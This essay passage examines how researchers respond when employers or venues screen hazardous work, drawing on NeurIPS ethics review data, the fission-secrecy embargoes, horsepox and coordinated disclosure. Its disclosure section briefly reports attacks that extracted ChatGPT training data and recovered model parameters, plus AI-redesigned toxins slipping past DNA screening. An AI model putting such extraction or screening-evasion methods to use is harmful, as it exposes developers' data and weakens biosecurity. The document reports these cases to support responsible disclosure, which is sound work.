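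Shares also give staff a reason to follow the employer's publication rules, because companies often hand them over gradually and an employee who loses her job can lose the rest. Breaking the rules usually affects the share price too little to matter to one person. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares spread evenly over four years, and considers releasing a blocked paper after the first year. Dismissal would cost her the remaining $3 million. If the paper would be worth $100,000 to her later career, she is better off not releasing it whenever the chance of dismissal is above about 3%.

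The institute's conclusion may therefore be right about many company researchers, though for a different reason. They keep blocked work private because their employer can take away their income, and the prospect of a conference acceptance has little effect on that decision. The same incentive applies to anything the employer wants kept private. It leads researchers to withhold harmless but embarrassing results, and it gives them no reason to hold back a hazardous paper that the company has approved. The incentive weakens once an employee has received and sold her shares.

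Inside a company, a researcher's standing can depend on work that nobody outside will read. Managers can examine an experiment's results, run the code and see whether the next model improved, so they rely less on outside reviewers than a university committee does. There is little public evidence about how AI companies decide promotions, but this is one plausible reason why being refused permission to publish would matter less to a researcher's career there.

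Other employers can't inspect secret work, so researchers need some public sign of what they did. A contributor list is one such sign, and it credits people by name without revealing how the system works. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, lists the people who worked on each part of the project, such as training and evaluation, but omits the model's size, its training data and the details of the method. A recruiter can see from such a list which team someone belonged to, but not which ideas were theirs or whether those ideas were any good.

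A known role in a famous system can greatly help a researcher's career. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Both men have had important roles inside companies, but they also became known through published research, Shazeer as a co-author of the transformer paper. With that publication record, they can publish little now and keep their reputations. A younger researcher who spends her whole career on secret models may find it harder to build a reputation like theirs.

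Published author lists can also help competitors decide whom to hire. Thirteen of the 29 authors named on the AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind, and two of them followed Jumper to Anthropic. Rivals might well have found such people anyway, since the field's leading researchers tend to know one another. Still, a company worried about losing staff has one more reason to avoid publishing detailed papers with named authors.

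Patents can replace papers as a credit that other employers can check, because they name their inventors. They also give the company legal rights over the invention. But an applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so a patent makes the method public. This can be worthwhile for commercially sensitive research, because competitors can't legally use the method without permission. Patenting hazardous research, however, is no safer than publishing it in a paper, because legal rights won't stop a criminal from using the method.

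An employer's name and references from colleagues can substitute for publications, but they work best for people who plan to stay in industry. A new PhD whose first three years of work remain secret can still list the company on her résumé, and any colleagues who have moved to another AI company can vouch for her there. A university hiring committee would have almost nothing to read, so researchers who hope to return to academia still have good reason to push for permission to publish.

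## What researchers do when a venue screens or refuses risky work

Even after an employer approves a paper, a conference or journal can refuse it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute expected researchers whose papers were refused to keep the work to themselves, and others to turn to safer subjects. Both predictions are hard to test because AI conferences hardly ever refuse papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS rejected four in 2020 and one from its main programme in 2021, out of more than 18,000 submissions in total. There is much better evidence about what authors do when reviewers object but might still accept the paper.

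Apart from dropping the work, an author who meets an objection, or expects one, can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the author does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply in substance | Changes the experiment, the data or what goes public | The submitted and final versions differ in method, data or code |
| Comply in form only | Changes the wording | New text on ethics, but the same method and the same release |
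| Avoid the topic | Picks another project | The same people work on it less, in preprints as well as submissions |
| Try another venue | Submits the same work elsewhere | A refused submission matches a paper published later |
| Release informally | Posts the work without peer review | The first public version is dated after the refusal |

The institute predicted that researchers would drop refused work. Dropping a paper leaves no public trace, so nobody can count how many refused papers were abandoned.

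### NeurIPS starts asking about harm

In 2019, people on Twitter attacked several papers that NeurIPS had accepted, including one on generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice. An organiser of the 2020 conference told Shevlane that the previous committee had passed the problem on and said it really needed dealing with. The 2020 organisers responded with two measures.

First, they asked authors to add a broader impact statement, a section on the work's possible benefits and harms to society. It didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could say it didn't apply if their paper was very theoretical. A paper could not be rejected for a poor statement, but a good one might help a paper that had raised concerns get accepted.

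The other measure was ethics review. Technical reviewers and area chairs could flag papers for ethical problems. If a flagged paper was likely to be accepted, the organisers sent it to ethics reviewers, whose opinion was then considered in the decision. The organisers had recruited these reviewers through senior researchers in algorithmic fairness and the ethics teams of company laboratories. They gave the reviewers no specific guidance on what counted as harm to society, hoping that precedents would build up over time.

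Shevlane reports that ethics reviewers examined thirteen NeurIPS papers in 2020 and that the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports four rejections, but *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) says NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year. Both accounts could be right if the four papers also had technical weaknesses. Shevlane's figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the conference's own report.

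The published accounts give the number of rejected papers but not their titles, so outsiders can't find out whether the authors posted them online, submitted them elsewhere or gave up. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that in past cases of this kind it gave authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. These rejections are a weak test of the institute's prediction because the authors could still hope to be accepted at the same conference.

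### What authors wrote

About 90% of the 2020 papers included an impact statement, with an average length of about seven sentences, according to an analysis by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues that Shevlane cites. Many authors resented the task. One respondent to a survey that year wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said writing the statement had made them think about the effects of their work.

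Authors had good reason to keep the statements bland. An academic who works on general training methods told Shevlane that authors avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer, because they don't want a paper rejected over a disagreement about ethics. People in his field wrote about safe subjects such as climate change, often because they had seen others do so on social media. A few interviewees expected companies to have lawyers and publicity staff check their researchers' statements, since a journalist could easily turn an admission into a headline.

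This incentive to avoid controversial topics affects how authors describe their research, whereas the institute predicted that researchers would change the research itself. For example, an author can stop mentioning surveillance but keep improving the same face-recognition method.

Researchers who submitted a paper on training robots to ICLR first wrote that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks, might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked for the implications of this particular paper. The researchers replaced it with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact, which told readers less about what worried them.

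NeurIPS replaced its required separate statement with a checklist in 2021. In its current handbook, NeurIPS advises reviewers to generally reward authors, not punish them, for being open about a paper's limitations and possible harms. This may help, though authors still don't know in advance whether their reviewers will follow the advice.

### Changes of substance and changes of wording

NeurIPS expanded ethics review in 2021 and applied it to every flagged paper, regardless of its chances of acceptance. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) calls the purpose of the review "educational, not prohibitive". The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight teams did enough for their papers to be accepted. Authors were less responsive when acceptance didn't depend on it, and replied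 to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%). The comparison is rough, because the eight teams also had clearer instructions. Still, it suggests that researchers will do quite a lot to secure acceptance, as the institute assumed.

Ethics reviewers sometimes asked researchers for further experiments, a different dataset or limits on sharing code and data. In many cases they asked only for more discussion in the paper.

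One of the eight papers described a way to identify people by how they play chess. The introduction implied that the method might also work on other behaviour, such as writing, and the program chairs wanted the authors to address the danger to privacy. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings like chess before somebody builds them for riskier ones. NeurIPS then accepted the paper. Shevlane thinks the authors invented this justification afterwards and considers the case a simple change of language.

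Another 2021 paper offered a way to steer the text that language models generate. An ethics reviewer objected that the paper didn't acknowledge how hard it is to reduce the risks of such systems, and the authors copied the reviewer's phrasing into it. Shevlane's examples come from his notes on 14 papers and their reviews, so they show that new wording can be enough to resolve an objection, but not how often it is.

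NeurIPS rejected only one paper from the main programme on ethical grounds that year. The chairs thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. They might have fixed it with a few more months, so the rejection doesn't mean that the paper was too dangerous to publish.

### Why NeurIPS refuses so few papers

Shevlane attributes the small number of rejections to how conferences work. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, but AI's largest effects come from many papers together. Researchers published the backpropagation algorithm in 1986, and nearly every neural network is now trained with it. Nobody could have judged its effects from that paper, because those effects depended on later techniques and far more powerful computers. Authors and reviewers also have little idea who will use a paper and no power to stop them.

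Rejection is also too harsh to use regularly. One AI safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are roughly the best ones, because they add the most to what AI can do. NeurIPS could hardly reject its best papers every year. For example, OpenAI delayed its paper on the GPT-3 language model because it feared speeding up the field, and NeurIPS gave that paper a Best Paper award in 2020.

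Ethics reviewers tend to focus on problems that authors can fix. When one team improved a vision system with brain recordings from monkeys, the ethics reviewers asked how the team had treated the monkeys. Shevlane contrasts this with 1939, when physicists who feared a Nazi bomb arranged for a journal to register papers on nuclear fission but withhold them from publication. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result elsewhere. The physicists were trying to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, whereas NeurIPS mostly tries to make researchers think. Shevlane did not measure whether it succeeds, and his research ended in 2022.

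The conference's own figures fit his account up to that point and for a year afterwards.

| Year | Main-programme submissions | Papers flagged or reviewed | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 or 419 flagged | Not given |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 flagged | Not given |

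For 2022, NeurIPS (2023) gives a figure of 362, while *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives 419. Neither explains the difference. *Reflections* also reports on a separate programme for datasets and benchmarks, where 31 of the 81 flagged papers had confirmed ethical problems. Four of these were serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

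Most flags have little to do with hazardous research. In 2023, reviewers flagged 122 papers in the main programme for discrimination or bias, 91 for privacy and security, and 76 for harmful applications or impact. Those 76 papers were about 0.6% of submissions, and some were probably flagged by mistake.

Ethics flag rates from 2022 and 2023 don't show that researchers moved to safer work. The share of flagged papers across both programmes fell from 4.37% to 3.77%, which the 2023 ethics chairs took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That could have included moving to safer topics, but the chairs had also changed the form, so that reviewers who flagged a paper in the main programme had to name at least one area of concern. In 2022, 80 flagged papers there had no area marked. Excluding those 80, the main programme's flag rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023.

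### Whether another committee would notice

Bengio and colleagues report an experiment relevant to authors who try another venue. NeurIPS sent 882 of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

If the first committee flagged a paper, the second had only about a 13% chance (3 in 23) of flagging it too. The chance for a paper chosen at random was 2.5%, so the flags carried some information. With numbers this small, the true figure could easily be half or twice 13%. Even so, an author who ignores an ethical objection and submits the paper elsewhere will probably not meet the objection again. Both committees worked for the same conference and followed the same guidelines, and different conferences may agree even less.

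The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Of the papers that two of them reviewed, both found an ethical problem in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the rest. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because they found them badly presented.

Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 20% of all submissions. That is about 24 more withdrawals than the usual rate would produce. Some of these authors may have been looking for an easier venue, but flagged papers were also accepted less often (16%, compared with 25.6% overall). Researchers would have to trace where the withdrawn papers went to settle the question.

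### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS still describes its ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. For 2026, it scheduled the main round for 6 to 20 July, two months after the submission deadline, and limited each reviewer to five papers. Its code of ethics rules out research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. In the same code, NeurIPS expects anyone who exposes a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. For most other dangers, including fraud and impersonation, it asks authors to consider the risk and be open about it.

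The code's penalties are more serious than its tone suggests. NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication status, inform the authors' institutions and give their names to other conferences. These penalties could in principle deter authors from releasing a refused paper informally, but the code does not list doing so as a breach. It does prohibit circulating work that facilitates illegal activity, which might cover a few extreme cases.

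ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code. Its *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly tied to their methods, applications or data. They don't have to deal fully with speculative misuse of general-purpose methods, which exempts much of the work that worried Shevlane's interviewees. ICML also lists practices that the European Union's AI Act bans, such as using personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime or using biometric data to infer sexual orientation, and makes authors responsible for complying wherever the law applies.

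ICLR's code of ethics covers everyone from authors to sponsors, but ICLR describes it as a set of principles that nobody should treat as prescriptive. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has stricter written rules. Since 2025 it has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work in a dedicated section of the submission, and to share their code and data or explain why they can't.

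Outsiders can't easily tell how these rules work in practice. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and an accepted paper's ethics reviews are published only if its authors choose to publish them. It is even harder for outsiders to learn what happens to flagged papers that the conference rejects.

### Two papers about faces

In May 2020, Harrisburg University announced that three of its researchers had built software to predict whether someone was likely to be a criminal from a photo of their face. The university claimed the software was 80% accurate and had no racial bias, and said Springer Nature would publish a paper on it in a book series. More than a thousand academics signed an open letter against publication, arguing that crime data reflect whom the police arrest and the courts convict. Springer Nature replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review. It kept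 the reviews confidential, so it isn't clear whether the reviewers objected to the ethics, the science or both.

The university took down its announcement and said that the authors were revising the paper. No version seems to have appeared since. This is the closest public example in AI of what the institute predicted, but the authors faced much more than a rejection, because their university had withdrawn its support for the announcement and anyone who published the paper could expect the same protest.

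The idea was already public. In 2016, two researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had posted a preprint with a similar claim, which attracted wide attention without peer review. In January 2020, another Springer journal published a paper on detecting criminal tendencies from faces, then retracted it that summer because the authors had not sought approval from an ethics committee.

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a paper on software that guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Shown one gay man and one heterosexual man, the software identified the gay man 81% of the time. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had already accepted the paper. After gay rights groups condemned it, the journal reviewed the ethics again and then published it.

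Wang and Kosinski said they had hesitated to publish but wanted to warn people about what existing tools could do. Critics replied that the software might be detecting glasses, make-up and camera angles. Nobody refused the paper, so the case is little help in understanding what authors do after a refusal, but it does show how hard it is for a journal to act late. By the time the editors reconsidered, newspapers around the world had reported the findings, and a refusal would have changed the authors' publication record more than public knowledge.

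### Biology's longer record

Biology journals have screened papers for dual-use risk, meaning the risk that someone could use legitimate research to do harm, since the early 2000s, and they have flagged very few. The American Society for Microbiology reported that it sent only two of the roughly 14,000 manuscripts it received in 2002 to its publications board for closer security review. Of the 155 biomedical journals that responded to a 2011 survey by David Resnik and colleagues, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use research, and 5.8% had reviewed any such research in the previous five years.

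Neither figure counts refusals, which must be even rarer. The low numbers may mean that few dangerous papers exist, that editors miss them, or that biologists withhold their riskiest work from journals. The third explanation would support the institute, but the figures are also consistent with the other two.

The best-documented case of displacement in biology concerns horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox from mail-order DNA fragments, working with Tonix, a company that wanted to develop a vaccine. The work cost about $100,000 and alarmed biosecurity specialists because somebody could probably make smallpox in much the same way.

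*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. An editor at *Science* reportedly told the authors that it didn't offer enough new biology to justify the administrative burden of a dual-use paper, so the security risk seems to have been only part of the reason. The authors then submitted it to *PLOS ONE*, which requires research to be sound but not especially novel. A committee there decided that the benefits outweighed the danger, and the journal published the paper in January 2018.

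The work became public despite the refusals. Evans had described it to an advisory committee of the World Health Organization in 2016, and the company had announced it in a press release before *Science*'s own news section covered it in July 2017. The journals delayed the full method by some months at most. Evans and his colleagues did not need to post a preprint, because another journal was willing to publish the work formally. The institute would have expected their need for a formal publication to keep the work quiet, but it led them to keep submitting the paper.

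The case is famous because the paper came out. If a laboratory had given up after the second rejection, outsiders would not have heard about it.

### What researchers said they would accept

Researchers have at least said they would accept some screening. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people whose papers NeurIPS or ICML had accepted. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Among respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review for work with some chance of harmful effects.

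The survey question defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Someone could support that and still object to a conference refusing their paper. Most respondents also wanted openness, but more for some parts of a project than others. While 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Many would therefore probably accept limits on releasing a model more readily than limits on publishing the paper about it.

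Researchers' convictions may also steer them away from a topic, even when no conference discourages it. In the survey, 31% of those asked said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. These are stated intentions, and people who answer surveys about AI governance may care more about it than those who don't. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities.

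No later survey appears to have repeated the question about pre-publication review. Zhang and colleagues ran their survey before GPT-3, Google's 2023 rule on releasing AI papers and DeepMind's six-month embargo. Researchers now have stronger reasons to worry about misuse, but many also know from experience how an employer can use a review to protect itself.

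## Ways to credit researchers without releasing every detail

When a conference refuses a hazardous paper, its authors lose the credit for it, so they have a reason to release the work some other way. If they mainly want recognition, they could receive it while the dangerous part stays private, at least for a time. Physicists tried this around the start of the Second World War, and a team working on AI and biology tried a new version in 2025.

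### Szilard's appeal to Paris

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. This gave Szilard a dated claim to the idea, as an ordinary patent would, but almost nobody could read it.

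In March 1939 Szilard and his friends proposed something similar for the whole field. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, and the journals would hold them until it was clear that printing them would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The journals' records would establish who had been first. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

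Szilard also noticed that the private exchange gave laboratories a reason to join. If the Americans withheld their papers while Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris kept publishing, the Americans could read Joliot's results but he couldn't read theirs.

Joliot refused, partly because the proposal came too late. Szilard had first written to him on 2 February. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard promised to cable if the American physicists agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot that he was also working on fission, without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot's group reported that splitting uranium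 does release neutrons.

The full proposal reached Paris about two weeks later. Joliot and his colleagues called it reasonable but turned it down. Joliot believed in open science. The group doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They needed money to develop nuclear power and thought they might not get it if others published first. They expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that a laboratory in Washington had beaten them to the discovery.

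Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, instead blames a letter in the American journal *Physical Review*. Weart could use Joliot's papers and a colleague's recollections, so his version is probably more reliable.

A date of receipt would have protected the group's priority among physicists who knew about the scheme. It would have done much less for their funding, since a sponsor can't reward a result it hasn't heard of, and it didn't address Joliot's belief in openness. On 7 April the group submitted a second paper, which estimated that each split released three or four neutrons. The Columbia physicists gave up and told the *Physical Review* to print their own papers. After the French estimate appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments to the possibility of a chain reaction.

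### The embargo that held

American physicists managed a similar embargo a year later. Szilard first asked the *Physical Review* to hold one of his own papers and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. He also told a government committee that physicists who were not yet well known should be compensated for not publishing, perhaps with extra salary, but the committee did not act on the suggestion.

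In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing a way to handle papers on fission. An editor who had doubts about a paper would send it to Breit, who would usually circulate it to a small committee and then tell the editor whether to print it. A limited number of physicists working on the subject could still read the withheld papers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit, so authors would get credit for both the discovery and their restraint.

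The plan was entirely voluntary, and Smyth called it very successful. The war had changed people's minds. German troops were overrunning France when Breit sent his letters, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. An author who disagreed with him had no preprint server to turn to. Before long most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

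Weart thinks that withholding one measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but he did so when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German scientists measured the same quantity incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

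Researchers can still get credit for a paper that is withheld for years. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes two letters reporting a new element, which physicists submitted to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941. The journal printed them in April 1946 with the dates on which it had received them. Two of the authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Seaborg could wait because he spent the war working on plutonium among colleagues who knew what he had found, but a postdoc who has to apply for jobs next year can't wait five years to list a paper on her CV.

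The authors lost more time because nobody had decided in advance who would end the embargo. The government described plutonium in Smyth's report in August 1945. The following March, Tate drew up his list of 18 withheld papers and wrote to the president of the American Physical Society, who replied three weeks later that further delay would do actual harm. Another adviser told Tate that he had no legal duty to consult anyone, but that a prudent man would. By the time the two letters appeared in print, their main secret had been public for about eight months.

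Authors could get a dated claim to their work without an editor by using a hash function, which turns a file into a short code. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file. An author who posts the code now and the paper in two years can prove that the paper existed when the code was posted. But the code doesn't show whether the paper is right. A dishonest author could post codes for ten contradictory papers and later reveal only the one that turned out to be correct. An editor who reads the paper can prevent this, and can also vouch for the work to an employer.

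Even a well-documented date might not restore everything an author loses by waiting, since structural biologists who lost a race to publish also tended to end up in weaker journals. A conference could reduce this loss by judging a paper's novelty as of the day it arrived, but other researchers would still have had months to build on the rival's version.

### Credit that only colleagues can see

Some research stays secret for decades, but the people who do it still want recognition. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how scientists and managers in America's national laboratories built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and committees. A physicist could present a result, hear criticism and gain a reputation, but only among people with security clearance. Everyone else had to wait until the government declassified the work, if it ever did.

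Manley wrote *Secret science* (1950) for scientists who had to "stand by helplessly" while officials processed their papers for release. He explained that scientists themselves judged what to declassify, which probably made the wait easier to accept.

At the weapons laboratories, a successful test seems to have mattered at least as much as a paper. In *Designed for death*, Caldicott interviewed the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who said that life there revolved around designing and testing weapons, and that designers lived for finding ways to make a bomb smaller and lighter or more powerful. A test gave them a result that colleagues could hardly dispute. Gusterson found that some designers were bitter that the United States stopped testing in 1992. They had lost the experiment at the center of their work, and outsiders had little idea what they had already achieved.

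Secrecy did not stop weapons design from developing. Gusterson (2005) followed three generations of weapons designers and found that the first two behaved much like scientists anywhere, with a burst of new ideas and then steady work to fill the gaps. So a closed community can keep able people productive for a long time. But Westwick attributes the scientists' acceptance of secrecy partly to patriotism. Researchers at a private AI company may feel less patriotic about their work and want more money instead.

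A closed community can do little to secure credit for its members when outsiders make the same discovery. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related one in 1974. None of the three could publish. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. People still call it RSA, after their initials. The five who published later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

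GCHQ revealed its cryptographers' work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Secrecy had kept Cocks's method from the public for about four years but delayed his credit for twenty-four. GCHQ could arguably have acknowledged him much sooner, since the method was no longer secret after 1977. But an institution has little reason to hurry, because the delay does it almost no harm.

American cryptographers outside government kept their public credit under a much looser arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, worried that academic papers would help other countries protect theirs. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their manuscripts before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Authors lost very little when the agency had no objection,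 but an author who agreed to drop a paper after an objection got nothing in return.

The review also depended on everyone who had a copy of a paper keeping it private. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Xerox agreed, but a copy had reached the programmer and activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### A deadline for the developer

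Security researchers face a different problem, because someone can often remove the danger if given a little time. Coordinated disclosure formalizes their custom of warning the developer first. The developer gets a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair the flaw, and then the researcher publishes. Few people know about the flaw during that period, which helps protect users, and the deadline assures the researcher that the developer can't postpone the paper forever.

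Ninety days is a short wait by the standards of academic publishing. NeurIPS took about twenty weeks to review papers in 2026, so if an author had reported a flaw on the day she submitted her paper, the ninety days would have ended before the conference made its decision. She would only have had to delay the preprint.

AI researchers have reported flaws in widely used language models to the developers before publishing, and still received credit for the work. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that they could get ChatGPT to reveal passages from its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August, waited 90 days and released their paper in late November. ICLR later accepted a version of it.

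In March 2024 Carlini and another group of colleagues published a way to recover some of the parameters of commercial language models. They had told the affected companies first, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. ICML gave the paper a best paper award that summer. At OpenAI's request, the paper left out the size of one part of a ChatGPT model. Within days, researchers at the University of Southern California posted a paper on the same weakness that included their own estimate of the size.

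Carlini's team therefore kept its priority by less than a week. Both groups published, so coming second would not have been a disaster, but the close timing shows why researchers want a deadline. OpenAI's request also achieved very little, because a second group had reached the same point and hadn't made the same promise.

Some experts want to extend coordinated disclosure beyond security flaws. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reports their suggestion that researchers could hold back other potentially harmful computer science papers until a countermeasure is also ready to publish. Unlike a 90-day rule, such a wait might never end. The developer may be unable to fix the flaw, for example because thousands of people have already downloaded the open model that contains it. And if every model has the same weakness, the researcher has to warn many companies at once, and any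 of them might leak the news.

Developers can also mistreat people who report flaws. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist, said in a Microsoft Research podcast that people at the hacker conference DEF CON still tell stories of companies doing this when they tried to disclose flaws responsibly, for example in pacemakers.

### A gatekeeper for the dangerous data

Alexanian was talking about a project in which the flaw was easy to patch but the paper was hard to publish. Companies that make DNA to order check each order for sequences that could produce something dangerous, such as the toxin ricin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign ricin on a computer. The new versions would probably keep ricin's structure, but their sequences were different enough that nearly all of them passed the screening software.

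Horvitz's team told the companies privately, and Wittmann says the companies patched their software for ricin within a week or two. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the total number of variants at more than 75,000. The updated software missed a small fraction of them. In July 2024 the team informed the other members of the industry's consortium.

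Up to this point, the team had followed ordinary coordinated disclosure. But publishing a list of sequences that had once evaded the screening could still help someone get them past a supplier that had not updated its software. Some government officials and biosecurity experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the details, while others said that nobody should share them at all. Wittmann estimates that the team spent between one and a half and nearly two years deciding what to release.

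The team submitted a cautious version to *Science*. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the journal rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Reviewers wanted some of the details the authors had deliberately left out, and the authors resisted. Under the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's argument, a refusal should instead discourage authors from releasing hazardous details.

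They settled on tiered access, and Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published the main findings openly in *Science*. They gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation where Alexanian works. She describes three kinds of restricted material, in order of how much work each would save an attacker:

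1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught.
3. The code for generating and testing them.

Applicants for access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything. Alexanian says most people with a recognisable institution and a reason to use the data should get it, and those without an affiliation can explain why. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can reply.

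The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Tate and his advisers had to settle such questions by letter after the war.

*Science* accepted the scheme as a substitute for publishing everything. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. The researchers got a paper in one of the most prestigious journals, and other scientists got more information than they would have had otherwise. Alexanian points out that the team's December 2024 preprint contained much less information than the *Science* paper published ten months later.

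Most researchers would find this hard to copy. The team included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who could pay for an endowment and wait two years for a paper. A doctoral student with a similar result would need an existing gatekeeper. Alexanian says IBBIS is talking to other researchers about handling their data the same way, which would spread the cost.

A gatekeeper can also make mistakes, and the risk grows with every person it approves. If each of 100 independent users has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If careful vetting reduces each user's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. An attacker could also bypass the gatekeeper and rebuild the material, since Horvitz and Wittmann used only open tools. Rebuilding it would take time and some expertise, but the restrictions wouldn't prevent it.

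People who use a tool on somebody else's computer are easier to supervise than people who have downloaded a file. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers for such tools, with checks on users that depend on how risky the tool is, and argues that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing use. IBBIS can ask a user to sign an agreement, but it can't easily see what happens to the data afterwards.

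### Whether anyone else can check the result

The reviewers at *Science* had a good reason to ask for more detail. If other scientists can't repeat a study, they may not notice its mistakes, and a prestigious journal will have endorsed work that nobody has checked. Fermi's wartime measurement of carbon, which was kept secret, could have corrected the German scientists' error, and Americans were glad that it didn't. But secrecy also left allies' errors uncorrected. French physicists who had escaped to England also preferred the rare form of hydrogen, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice.

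Tiered access partly answers this objection, because qualified scientists can still repeat the work. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) reused their restricted data for a second paper in another journal, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into about 700,000 short pieces to test whether screening tools would catch a toxin ordered in fragments. Two of the four patched tools reliably caught pieces only 50 DNA letters long, and the other two did better after an upgrade. Readers have to request this paper's data from IBBIS too.

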